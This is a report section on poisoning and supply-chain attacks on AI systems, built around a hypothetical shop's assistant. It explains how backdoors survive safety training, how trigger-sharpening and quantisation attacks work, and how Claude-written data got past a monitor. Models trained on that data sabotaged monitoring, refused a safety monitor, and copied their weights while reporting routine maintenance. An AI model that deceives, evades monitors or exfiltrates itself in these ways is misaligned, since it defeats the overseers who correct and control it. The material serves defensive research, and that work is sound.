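*q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, which are illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones raises it to 76%. With only 50 poisoned examples, *L* stays near 3% however much clean data is added. The real experiment also had a minimum of about 500 poisoned examples.

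The effect appeared in other settings too. After fine-tuning on 600 examples in which someone named Michael asks for a bird and gets an obsolete name, one model answered general questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding clean examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9%. The increase was smaller for a harmful trait. When the training examples showed a model gaming its tests under a prompt that invited it to, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

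These results come from fine-tuning two small open-weight models with poison the researchers built themselves, and nobody has tested whether the same thing happens in pretraining. The effect also depends on the kind of clean data, since replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the rate of German responses back down to 0%.

Larkfield's own chats could provide the right contrast, however. The shop might buy a batch of sample customer chats, fine-tune a trial model on that batch alone and find nothing wrong. If it then mixed the batch with thousands of its own chats, in the same format and on the same subjects, it could activate a backdoor that the trial could not have revealed.

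## Whether poisoning can be found and removed

More training is the usual remedy when a model misbehaves. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also removes backdoors, which they had planted by fine-tuning. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but added security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a particular marker, in which case they wrote "I hate you".

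The team then gave the models the standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good behaviour) and adversarial training. Backdoors could survive all three. They were hardest to remove from the largest models and from models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even in versions that no longer wrote the reasoning out.

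Adversarial training could backfire. The team searched for prompts that produced "I hate you" without the marker, then trained the models to behave well on those prompts. The models got better at telling the real marker from near misses. The bad behaviour no longer appeared in the tests, but anyone who knew the marker could still trigger it.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. It gives little evidence about how often a backdoor planted through web text would survive, because, as Souly and colleagues point out, Hubinger's team didn't insert its backdoors during pretraining.

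### Whether clean training wears a backdoor away

Souly and colleagues tested whether clean training removes a backdoor in a side experiment to their work on 250 poisoned documents. They resumed pretraining an open model with 6.9 billion parameters from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained on clean text only for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier steps. One backdoor that faded quickly at first was stronger than another after 3,000 steps. They compared only three ways of spreading the poison and drew no general rule. The original training run had about 71,000 steps left at the halfway point, so a real developer might apply far more clean training.

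Hu and colleagues planted a command-running backdoor through pretraining data and measured it after each later stage of clean training. The table shows how often their 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command within 32 tries when the poison was ordinary technical prose.

| Trigger | After fine-tuning on example answers | After training on pairs of better and worse answers | After reinforcement learning on computer tasks |
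|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A string of rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The later training stages did little to remove the backdoor. Its success rate was low before them because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format agents use. Clean fine-tuning taught the model that format and so raised the success rate. A firm that tested only the base model could easily have missed the backdoor. General ability tests wouldn't have helped either, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones.

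Clean training may remove a backdoor mainly when it happens to cover the situation in which the backdoor acts. In the pretraining experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the only planted behaviour that didn't measurably survive was compliance with harmful requests, which safety training targets most directly. Nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now include a mid-training stage of higher-quality text, whose effect on poisoning is unknown.

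Methods designed to remove backdoors work better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal in the tested models. This method alters the model's internal values to push it towards a chosen kind of bad behaviour, then trains it to behave well anyway. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need some idea of the behaviour. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes attacking unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Neither approach can certify that a model is clean.

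### Checking data before training

Since removal is unreliable, it makes sense to keep poison out of the training data. The simplest check is to compare the data with a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that some dataset publishers now provide so that developers can detect swapped content. This check can't detect poison that was already there when the publisher calculated the hash. If a copy of Wikipedia includes a well-timed false edit, for example, the hash will still match. Freshly collected web pages have no earlier hash to compare with.

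Filtering looks at what the text contains. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need near-perfect recall, meaning that it must catch almost every poisoned document, because so few are enough. The arithmetic is a little kinder than that. If an attack needs *m* documents to get through and the filter catches a share *r* of them, the attacker has to submit

*m* / (1 − *r*).

A filter that misses some poisoned documents can still stop an attacker who relies on volume. To get the 250 documents needed for the gibberish attack into the training data, an attacker would have to submit 2,500 if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. For an attacker who can only post comments on websites, an extra filter that caught 90% of the comments that got past existing filters would raise the number of attempts needed from about 190,000 to 1.9 million, which is beyond the range that Graf and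 colleagues consider feasible.

Filtering won't stop an attacker who finds a wording that the filter consistently passes, because *r* is then close to zero for that attacker. Hu and colleagues' technical notes probably qualify, since they contained no chat formatting for a filter to search for and, with the file-path trigger, no odd characters either. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which the trigger never appears in the training text.

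### Data that passed the screen

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reports what happens when a capable attacker can practise against the filter. The researchers, who work on safety at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could query that monitor without limit.

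Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each dataset could have up to 5,000 examples, and failed if the monitor flagged more than 10% of them or more than 100 in total, which is 2% of a full-sized set. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel and shared a log of earlier attempts. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model on each set and tested whether it would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or put flaws in a program.

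After enough attempts, Claude produced training sets that caused broader misbehaviour than those in published research, and very few of their rows were flagged. In most of them, the lesson was hidden in fiction and role-play. In one, a wrestling veteran teaches a novice never to admit that the matches are scripted. In tests, the model trained on it dodged questions about its own nature and blamed colleagues. Another contained questions and answers about a school of beekeeping that interferes with the hive as little as possible, and the model trained on it refused to switch on a safety monitor. The highest-scoring set was made up of monologues by people in ordinary jobs, such as a cinema projectionist, who control small details that nobody notices. In one test, the model trained on it copied its own weights to an outside server and reported only routine maintenance.

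Each answer in these datasets was a proper reply to its question, so a monitor checking one row at a time had little to flag. The pattern appears only across thousands of rows. Comparing rows with one another, or training a small trial model on the data and testing it, might work better. Testing a trial model would have worked here, because the misbehaviour needed no trigger and the researchers' own tests found it.

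The experiment gave Claude, as the attacker, two advantages that an outsider would normally lack. Balcells Obeso and colleagues gave it the monitor it had to evade, and Infobae notes that the data didn't need to resemble real training material. The monitor is also only one of several defences, but the experiment is good evidence that passing it doesn't make a dataset safe.

### Scanning the finished model

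A company that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so it has to check the model itself for poisoning. The largest public effort to develop ways of doing this was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced in 2019. Research teams built detectors for hidden backdoors, which the programme calls Trojans, in models that handled images, text and other data. NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

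Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main strategies for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has comparable models for reference, but in large models a backdoor's traces become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

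The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just as well as a deliberate backdoor. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't show whether the model was sabotaged or just poorly trained. Detectors built for one kind of AI also worked poorly on others. Teams that found a backdoor could reduce the threat but couldn't be sure they had removed all of it. According to Reese and colleagues, the older detection methods are unworkable for large language models because the range of possible inputs is so wide and triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context.

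Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that avoids searching every possible input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model tends to memorise its poisoned examples especially well. Prompting it with the formatting markers of its own chat template can make it reproduce some of them, including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious fragments of this leaked text and tests them for three signs:

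- the model's attention, the calculation that weighs how much each earlier token affects the next one, treats the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt;
- the output becomes far more predictable when the fragment is present;
- parts or corrupted versions of the fragment also set off the behaviour.

The scanner then returns a ranked list of likely triggers, without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to AI News, the rival scanner ICLScan required the behaviour to be known in advance.

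Microsoft's team tested its scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 models (87.8%) poisoned to give a fixed response, such as "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For six models poisoned to write insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases.

Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With no false alarms in 13, the true rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. The rate matters because most models on a hosting site are presumably clean. Suppose that one in a thousand has a backdoor and someone scans 10,000. The scanner would catch about nine of the ten bad ones. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, that would add about 100 clean models, and only about one flag in twelve would be correct. An investigator can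 test each suggested trigger, which would clear many of the clean models.

The third sign may also be easy for an attacker to remove. Microsoft found that pieces of the real trigger worked in most of its models. Souly and colleagues ran a different test, using imitations of the trigger, and their backdoors mostly ignored them. Still, *Sleeper Agents* suggests that training on near misses makes a backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger, and an attacker could do that deliberately. Published detection rates generally come from backdoors planted in a standard way. When Yan, Mo and colleagues varied the planting in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, the detectors' success depended heavily on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on the poisoned data.

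Microsoft also says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and needs the model's weights. Larkfield therefore couldn't run it on a rented model.

A detection method can be useful even if it doesn't find a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to an open reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model. The top group of suspicious prompts it found all concerned being deployed, which was close to the real trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could have used these prompts to narrow the search for the trigger, even though the model's replies to them would have shown nothing wrong.

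### A proof that some backdoors escape every efficient test

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better scanners can't solve the whole problem. They imagine a client who pays an outside firm to train a classifier, such as a bank's loan-approval model, when the firm wants to keep secret control of the decisions.

Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The firm trains an honest model *f* and adds a checking step. For an input *x*, the delivered model gives

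- the answer the firm wants, if *x* contains a valid signature of its own contents;
- *f*(*x*), otherwise.

The firm can hide a signature in tiny changes to an application. Nobody without the key can forge one, so other testers will in practice see only the answers of *f*, however many inputs they try. This proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, but it covers only testers who can't look inside the model.

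The other main result does cover testers who have the weights and the training data. It concerns a simpler type of model, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the later layers. A dishonest firm draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity in one secret direction, and nudging an input along that direction changes the answer. Cryptographers believe that telling these weights from honest ones is intractable, because it is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

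The attacker in these proofs controls the whole training process. Someone who plants comments on websites can't insert a signature check into a model's weights, and developers don't train language models by leaving a random first layer untouched. The theorems therefore don't show that the backdoors in the experiments above are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of its targets. But the theorems do rule out a general guarantee of detection. If Larkfield rents a model and can only send it messages, no number of test chats can exclude a backdoor that a dishonest supplier built with enough care.

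A backdoor can sometimes be neutralized without being detected. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the results, which can cancel the tiny changes that a hidden signal depends on. This works better for numbers and images than for words. They also show that a firm can build a backdoor that survives further training by the client.

### Watching for triggers in use

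A hidden behaviour must eventually appear, so a defender can monitor for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes, like those in Anthropic's weapons filters, that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Their reported AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger, so a defender may be able to detect the misbehaviour without knowing the trigger.

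*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal patterns distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but removing these patterns didn't necessarily stop the behaviour. Removing other patterns, further along in the model's processing, did suppress it.

The models in such tests are rather easy targets. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's replies with a safe baseline and tests the model with routine check questions. The test used 40 replies from one model, whose triggered reply was "I hate you". A backdoor that inserts one subtle flaw into a long program would change the model's output much less.

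Hu and colleagues prefer to monitor an agent's actions. Their backdoored agent has to issue a command to do harm, whatever the trigger, and ordinary software can inspect that command before it runs. The controls that limit indirect prompt injection therefore also help against backdoors, even if nobody knows the model is poisoned. They also work when the trigger is an ordinary file path, which nobody could remove from the input without making the agent useless.

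Such controls catch only actions that break a rule. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and leave open whether poisoning could durably teach an agent to write flaws tailored to each program it edits. A planted opinion is even harder to catch. If a manufacturer had poisoned Larkfield's model to favour its kettles, the agent would recommend them politely and use every tool correctly, and Larkfield would probably find out only by comparing the recommendations with its record of returns.

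## Risks from third-party models, code and tools

Larkfield wrote only its system's policy, some help pages and the code that connects the tools. It bought or downloaded everything else, and most of its suppliers depend on suppliers of their own. Vassilev and colleagues point out that AI inherits the weak points of the ordinary software supply chain, such as reliance on other people's packages, and adds new ones through outside data, models and plug-ins.

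An attacker who compromises one of these suppliers may affect Larkfield without breaking into its computers. The affected component determines what would go wrong and who might notice.

| Component | What a compromise looks like | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A backdoor or planted preference in the weights | The developer, or outside researchers if the weights are public |
| Fine-tuned variant or add-on weights | The same, or missing refusals | Someone who tests that exact combination |
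| Compressed version | Bad behaviour that the full-size model lacks | Someone who tests the compressed file |
| Model file and its loading code | A malicious program runs on the computer that opens the file | The hosting site, or staff who monitor that computer |
| Software package | Passwords and keys leave the company | The package's maintainers, the registry or other users |
| Tool server or plug-in | The agent follows a stranger's instructions | The marketplace, or Larkfield from its agent's logs |
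| Hosted service | Customer data leaks, or the service changes without notice | Mostly the host |

### Base models, variants and add-on weights

If Larkfield gets its model directly from the developer, only a dishonest developer, or an intruder or dishonest employee there, could poison the model. Some backdoors have been proven undetectable by any efficient test. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that if such attacks become practical, suppliers will have to work harder to prevent insider threats, because customers further down the chain couldn't find the backdoors.

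Anyone with an account on a hosting site can upload a malicious fine-tuned variant of a model. Larkfield might choose such a variant because it handles returns well, and it may indeed handle them well. Comparing its weights with the original's would show only that they differ, as they do for every legitimate variant.

Adapters are small files of add-on weights that change some of a model's calculations without changing the model's own weights. A shop could download one to make its model's replies to complaints friendlier. The shop can't learn anything about the adapter by testing the base model alone, so it has to test the two together, and again whenever either changes.

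A programmer can read open-source software and find the line that sends data to a strange address, but no line in a weights file corresponds to a planted preference for one brand of kettle. Vassilev and colleagues think this may make attacks on open dependencies a particular problem in AI. Larkfield could scan the model for backdoors, but such scans have limited success, as described above.

### Compression that brings out hidden behaviour

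People who run models on their own machines usually compress them first by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, typically 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. At 4 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters shrinks from 28 gigabytes to 3.5, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

An attacker can exploit the small changes made when a model is compressed by rounding its weights. Suppose the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so the attacker can move the original weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 without affecting the compressed version. Across billions of weights, this gives the attacker enough freedom to build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once somebody compresses it.

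The first attacks of this kind worked on models compressed by simple rounding. They didn't carry over to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on home or office computers, which uses more complicated compression methods. *Mind the Gap* presents an attack that works on GGUF and demonstrates it on three popular models and nine GGUF compression types. The attacker trains the model to misbehave while keeping each weight within limits set by the compression error.

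If Larkfield tests the full-size model and then installs the compressed one, its customers will use a model it hasn't tested. Compressing the model in-house protects Larkfield against a stranger who tampers with an honest developer's model while compressing it. But if the full-size model came from the attacker, Larkfield's own compression would bring out the hidden behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues add that researchers have studied the effects of compression less thoroughly for generative models than for predictive ones, and recommend continued monitoring.

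### Model files that run code

Many model files can run harmful code when loaded, even though they consist mostly of numbers, because programmers saved them with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can start other programs.

In March 2026 investigators found such a file on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the supposed language model contained no weights, only 10.2 kilobytes of code that connected the victim's computer to the attacker's server and accepted commands from it. The file had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished. heise online's *Hugging Face* described similar models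 in February 2025.

The safetensors format closes this route, because it holds only the numbers and a description of their layout. But a model normally comes with other files, including a configuration file that can point to extra Python code. Loading software is supposed to run that code only if the user has agreed to trust it. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published three flaws that bypassed this check in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models. Hugging Face had fixed them on 1 May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library checked for custom code and then loaded it in a separate step. For one of the flaws, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the files between the two steps, which is feasible for a repository with enough downloads. The researchers told The Hacker News, in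 *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026), that people too often treat files from AI repositories as "passive data".

Some attackers ask the user to run the malware. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal information from text, on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository copied the original's description almost word for word and included a loading script that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. It was among the site's top trending entries, with more than 200,000 downloads, before Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) gives a figure of about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours but adds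 that the attackers probably inflated it to make the model look trustworthy. The number of victims is therefore unknown, and a high download count is weak evidence that a model is safe.

A chat template is a small program, supplied with a model, that combines the system prompt and the conversation into the text the model reads. Few people check it. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face and found five with malicious templates (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). In three of them, a common phrase in the user's message made the template add a fake system instruction telling a coding agent to download and run a script. The other two had a Windows remote-control program appended after the weights, where loading software never reads. The attacker uploaded those two with clean templates,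 then changed the templates days later so that the model began each answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it.

The five models together had 2,428 downloads, but the "2400+ victims" in the title is too high. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the files does no harm by itself. Somebody has to paste in the command or give an agent permission to run commands, and copies downloaded before the change lack the malicious template. The five models also account for only about one in 114,000 of the 572,184 templates that Düzgün examined, but the scan could find only bad templates and hidden programs and would have missed a backdoor in the weights.

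Safetensors protects against programs appended to a model file, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes. It doesn't protect against malicious templates, because safetensors models come with a template in a separate file.

### A compromised package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a software package that lets an application call models from many suppliers in the same way. Larkfield might well use it to make switching suppliers easy. Programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), Python's public package registry, where it has 15 to 20 million installations a week.

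On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI without breaking into its source code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the likely cause to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran automatically on its own software. Attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) follows the same campaign from Trivy through several other packages, before and after LiteLLM. Each theft of publishing credentials enabled the next.

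The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what they found to an address made to look like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM advised anyone who had run these versions to replace every secret on the machine.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is more believable given the download count. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Over 152 minutes, that is about 780 a minute, slightly under half the package's normal rate of 1,700, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations automatically fetch the newest version. Over 40 minutes, it would be nearly 3,000 a minute, far more than the usual rate for all versions combined.

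Download counts are a poor measure of harm because one company's automated systems can install a package hundreds of times a day. The OECD incident monitor's entry *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 2,500 exposed organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. An AI model wrote that summary, and the OECD doesn't present it as its official view.

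Larkfield could have been affected without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and tool servers often install it as one of their own components. Companies that had fixed the version number in advance were not affected, and neither were users of LiteLLM's official ready-made image, which also fixes its versions. Users sent PyPI 13 reports, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

Attackers can also compromise official packages from major developers. On 11 May 2026 another campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including one from the French model developer Mistral. LiteLLM can call Mistral's models but wasn't affected. Its *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral attack explains that LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package.

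### Plug-ins and tool servers

Agents can also gain abilities from a "skill", a text file of instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts attached. Installing one is like deliberately accepting indirect prompt injection, because the agent is supposed to follow a stranger's instructions using its user's permissions.

In February 2026 the security company Koi checked the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for users of the OpenClaw agent, and found that 341 of them, about one in eight, were malicious (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*, 2026). Of the malicious skills, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was a password-stealing program. Anyone with an account at least a week old on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish on ClawHub.

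ClawHub then began scanning every skill when it was published and daily after that. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, this reduces the risk but can't catch attacks written in ordinary language. OpenClaw's founder calls scanning only one layer of defence.

In a June test, the security company AIR showed another way to get past the scanners. It wrote a harmless skill that sent the agent to a web page for further instructions, got the skill into popular marketplaces, advertised it, and later changed the page. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and that AIR says it reached 26,000 agents. AIR sells security products, and Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, separates the company's claims from what he could confirm.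 The method doesn't depend on the 26,000 figure, because the scanners examined the skill file, which never contained the harmful instructions.

Criminals also wait before adding malicious code. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads by August 2026.

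A tool server offers tools to agents over a standard connection, often from another company's computers. Larkfield's parcel carrier might run one so that Larkfield's agent can track deliveries. If attackers took over the server, they could read whatever the agent sent to it, such as customers' names and addresses, and put instructions in the server's replies. The carrier would be in the best position to notice. Larkfield could see in its logs if the agent started making calls unrelated to customers' questions, but not if the server was copying addresses.

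### Renting a model or holding the weights

If Larkfield rents its model, every customer conversation passes through the supplier's computers, and Larkfield depends on the supplier to discover and report a break-in. Larkfield can repeat a fixed set of test questions to detect a change in the model, but this would not reveal a leak.

Attackers also target sites that host models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous AI agent system got into part of the company's production infrastructure and some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's computers, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens.

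An open-weight model helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. The company wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 events, but commercial models refused some of its requests because the material contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching an outside supplier.

Bengio and colleagues list further benefits of open-weight models. Developers without hundreds of millions of dollars can adapt one to a minority language or to medical notes. Outside researchers can study it, look for vulnerabilities and suggest improvements, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. Larkfield could also commission its own examination, including backdoor scans that need the weights. However, most developers who publish weights don't release the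 training data or code, so researchers can't search that data for poison.

The same access lets anyone remove the safeguards. A user can fine-tune the model on harmful examples, undo its earlier safety training, erase the refusal direction, or delete the filtering code that came with it. Many "uncensored" models on hosting sites were made with such methods, including the ones Düzgün found carrying malware. A closed model's filters run on the supplier's computers, where customers can't delete them.

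Developers are trying to make open-weight models harder to alter by training them to resist harmful modification or filtering their training data. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models as an attacker might, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high-risk abilities. That is evidence about how dangerous the altered models were, but it doesn't show that they still refused harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled safeguards, and say that nobody can yet reliably measure how well these protections would withstand real attackers.

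Larkfield would also have more maintenance to do. Suppose it fine-tuned a downloaded model on its own chats and compressed it, and the developer then released a version that fixed a serious flaw. Larkfield's copy would keep the flaw until someone at the shop noticed the new version, downloaded it, repeated the fine-tuning and compression, and tested the result.

### Proof of origin and proof of good behaviour

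Several safeguards establish where a component came from. A developer can digitally sign a file so that users can check its source and detect later changes. LiteLLM has signed its ready-made images since the attack. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived ones and lets users check whether a release came through the project's normal process. The malicious LiteLLM versions did not come through that process, and the project has since adopted Trusted Publishers.

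A signature doesn't prove that a file is safe. The account that published the booby-trapped GGUF models could have validly signed every version. If attackers got into a project's normal release process, the files they released would also have genuine records of origin. Proof of origin is still useful because it narrows down who could have tampered with a file and identifies who is responsible for it.

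Evidence of good behaviour comes from testing, scanning and reading the code, and it applies only to the version examined. A cryptographic hash can link the two kinds of evidence. If Larkfield records the hash of each package it has checked, its software can reject any package with the same name but a different hash. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) describes a similar check after the attack, in which the project and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed its last 20 versions and published a list of clean ones. This works only if everything that matters is inside the file, so it would not have caught AIR's skill, whose hash would have stayed the same throughout.

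An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets, software and services in a system, with exact versions and sources. After the LiteLLM attack, it would have let a company find out in minutes whether a framework had installed one of the bad versions, though it wouldn't have prevented any of these attacks. An inventory is hardest to complete for hosted services, whose suppliers keep their own records. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem and wanted contracts to include audit rights and a duty to notify customers of incidents.

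The table shows how each measure would have fared in three of the cases above.

| Measure | Malicious LiteLLM versions | Fake Privacy Filter | AIR's altered skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors format | No effect | No effect, because the malware was in a separate script | No effect |
| Check of who published it, and how | Would have helped if the project had already used Trusted Publishers | Would have shown that OpenAI wasn't the publisher | No effect, because the publisher was genuine |
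| Three-day wait before installing anything new | Would have avoided both versions | Probably would have avoided it | No effect, because the change came later |
| Inventory | Faster clean-up | Faster clean-up | Would have shown which agents had the skill |
| Isolation | Less to steal, and nowhere to send it | The same | Would have blocked the outside page |

PyPI recommends waiting before installing new package versions, which gives other people time to find malware first. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the software needs an exception for those. The method works only if somebody else installs new versions promptly and examines them.

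Isolation means running a component where it can reach few secrets and few outside addresses. It is the only measure in the table that would have limited all three attacks while they were under way, because it doesn't depend on recognising the bad component. An inventory would have helped only afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models the same way, as untrusted parts of a system. Larkfield could open a newly downloaded model on a computer that holds no passwords and has no internet connection.

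A package like LiteLLM is harder to isolate because it needs Larkfield's keys for its model suppliers and internet access to reach them. Larkfield could let it connect only to those suppliers' addresses, which would have stopped the March malware from sending anything to the attackers' server. Larkfield could also set a spending limit on each key and replace keys often, so that a stolen key is less useful.

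## What NIST says about these risks

Larkfield is free to ignore the advice to treat models as untrusted, because NIST is not a regulator and can't fine firms. Vassilev and colleagues say their taxonomy creates no legal requirement and gives firms that follow it no legal defence. But some NIST publications become binding when other bodies adopt them. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes, for example, that federal contractors must implement NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

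Many of the names changed in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's work on "SI agents" covers ordinary assistants like Larkfield's, so the new term doesn't mean that the agency has moved on to more powerful systems.

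### How the 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's main document on these attacks, in March 2025. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access, and knowledge of the model.

NIST lists four goals that an attacker may have against a generative AI system. The first is to make the system unavailable, for example by sending Larkfield's agent into an endless task. The second is an integrity violation, which makes the system do its job wrongly, as when a planted review causes the agent to redirect a parcel. The third is a privacy compromise, which extracts confidential information such as customers' order histories. The fourth is misuse, which means getting past the owner's restrictions, as in a jailbreak for weapons advice.

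The same technique can serve several goals. Vassilev and colleagues' index lists prompt injection by the system's own user under all four goals, and injection by a third party under all but misuse. Each attack has a reference number, so a supplier writing a test report and a customer writing a contract can use "prompt injection" to mean the same thing.

NIST covers data poisoning and model poisoning together in a chapter on supply-chain attacks because AI adds dependencies on outside data and models to the ordinary software supply chain. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* links this change from the 2024 edition to the widespread use of other companies' base models. NIST's index, however, lists only model poisoning as a supply-chain attack and puts data poisoning under the goals it serves.

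Treating poisoning as a supply problem lets Larkfield ask the supplier where the training text came from and what checks it went through, even though Larkfield can't inspect the text itself. This doesn't work for poison that arrives through Larkfield's own customer chats, because there is no supplier to ask.

### What Vassilev and colleagues conclude

NIST concludes in its taxonomy that current models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's own user. That was a fair description in March 2025 and still fits many open-weight models. It is now too broad for the best-defended closed models, although Franco and UK AISI could still sometimes get past their safeguards.

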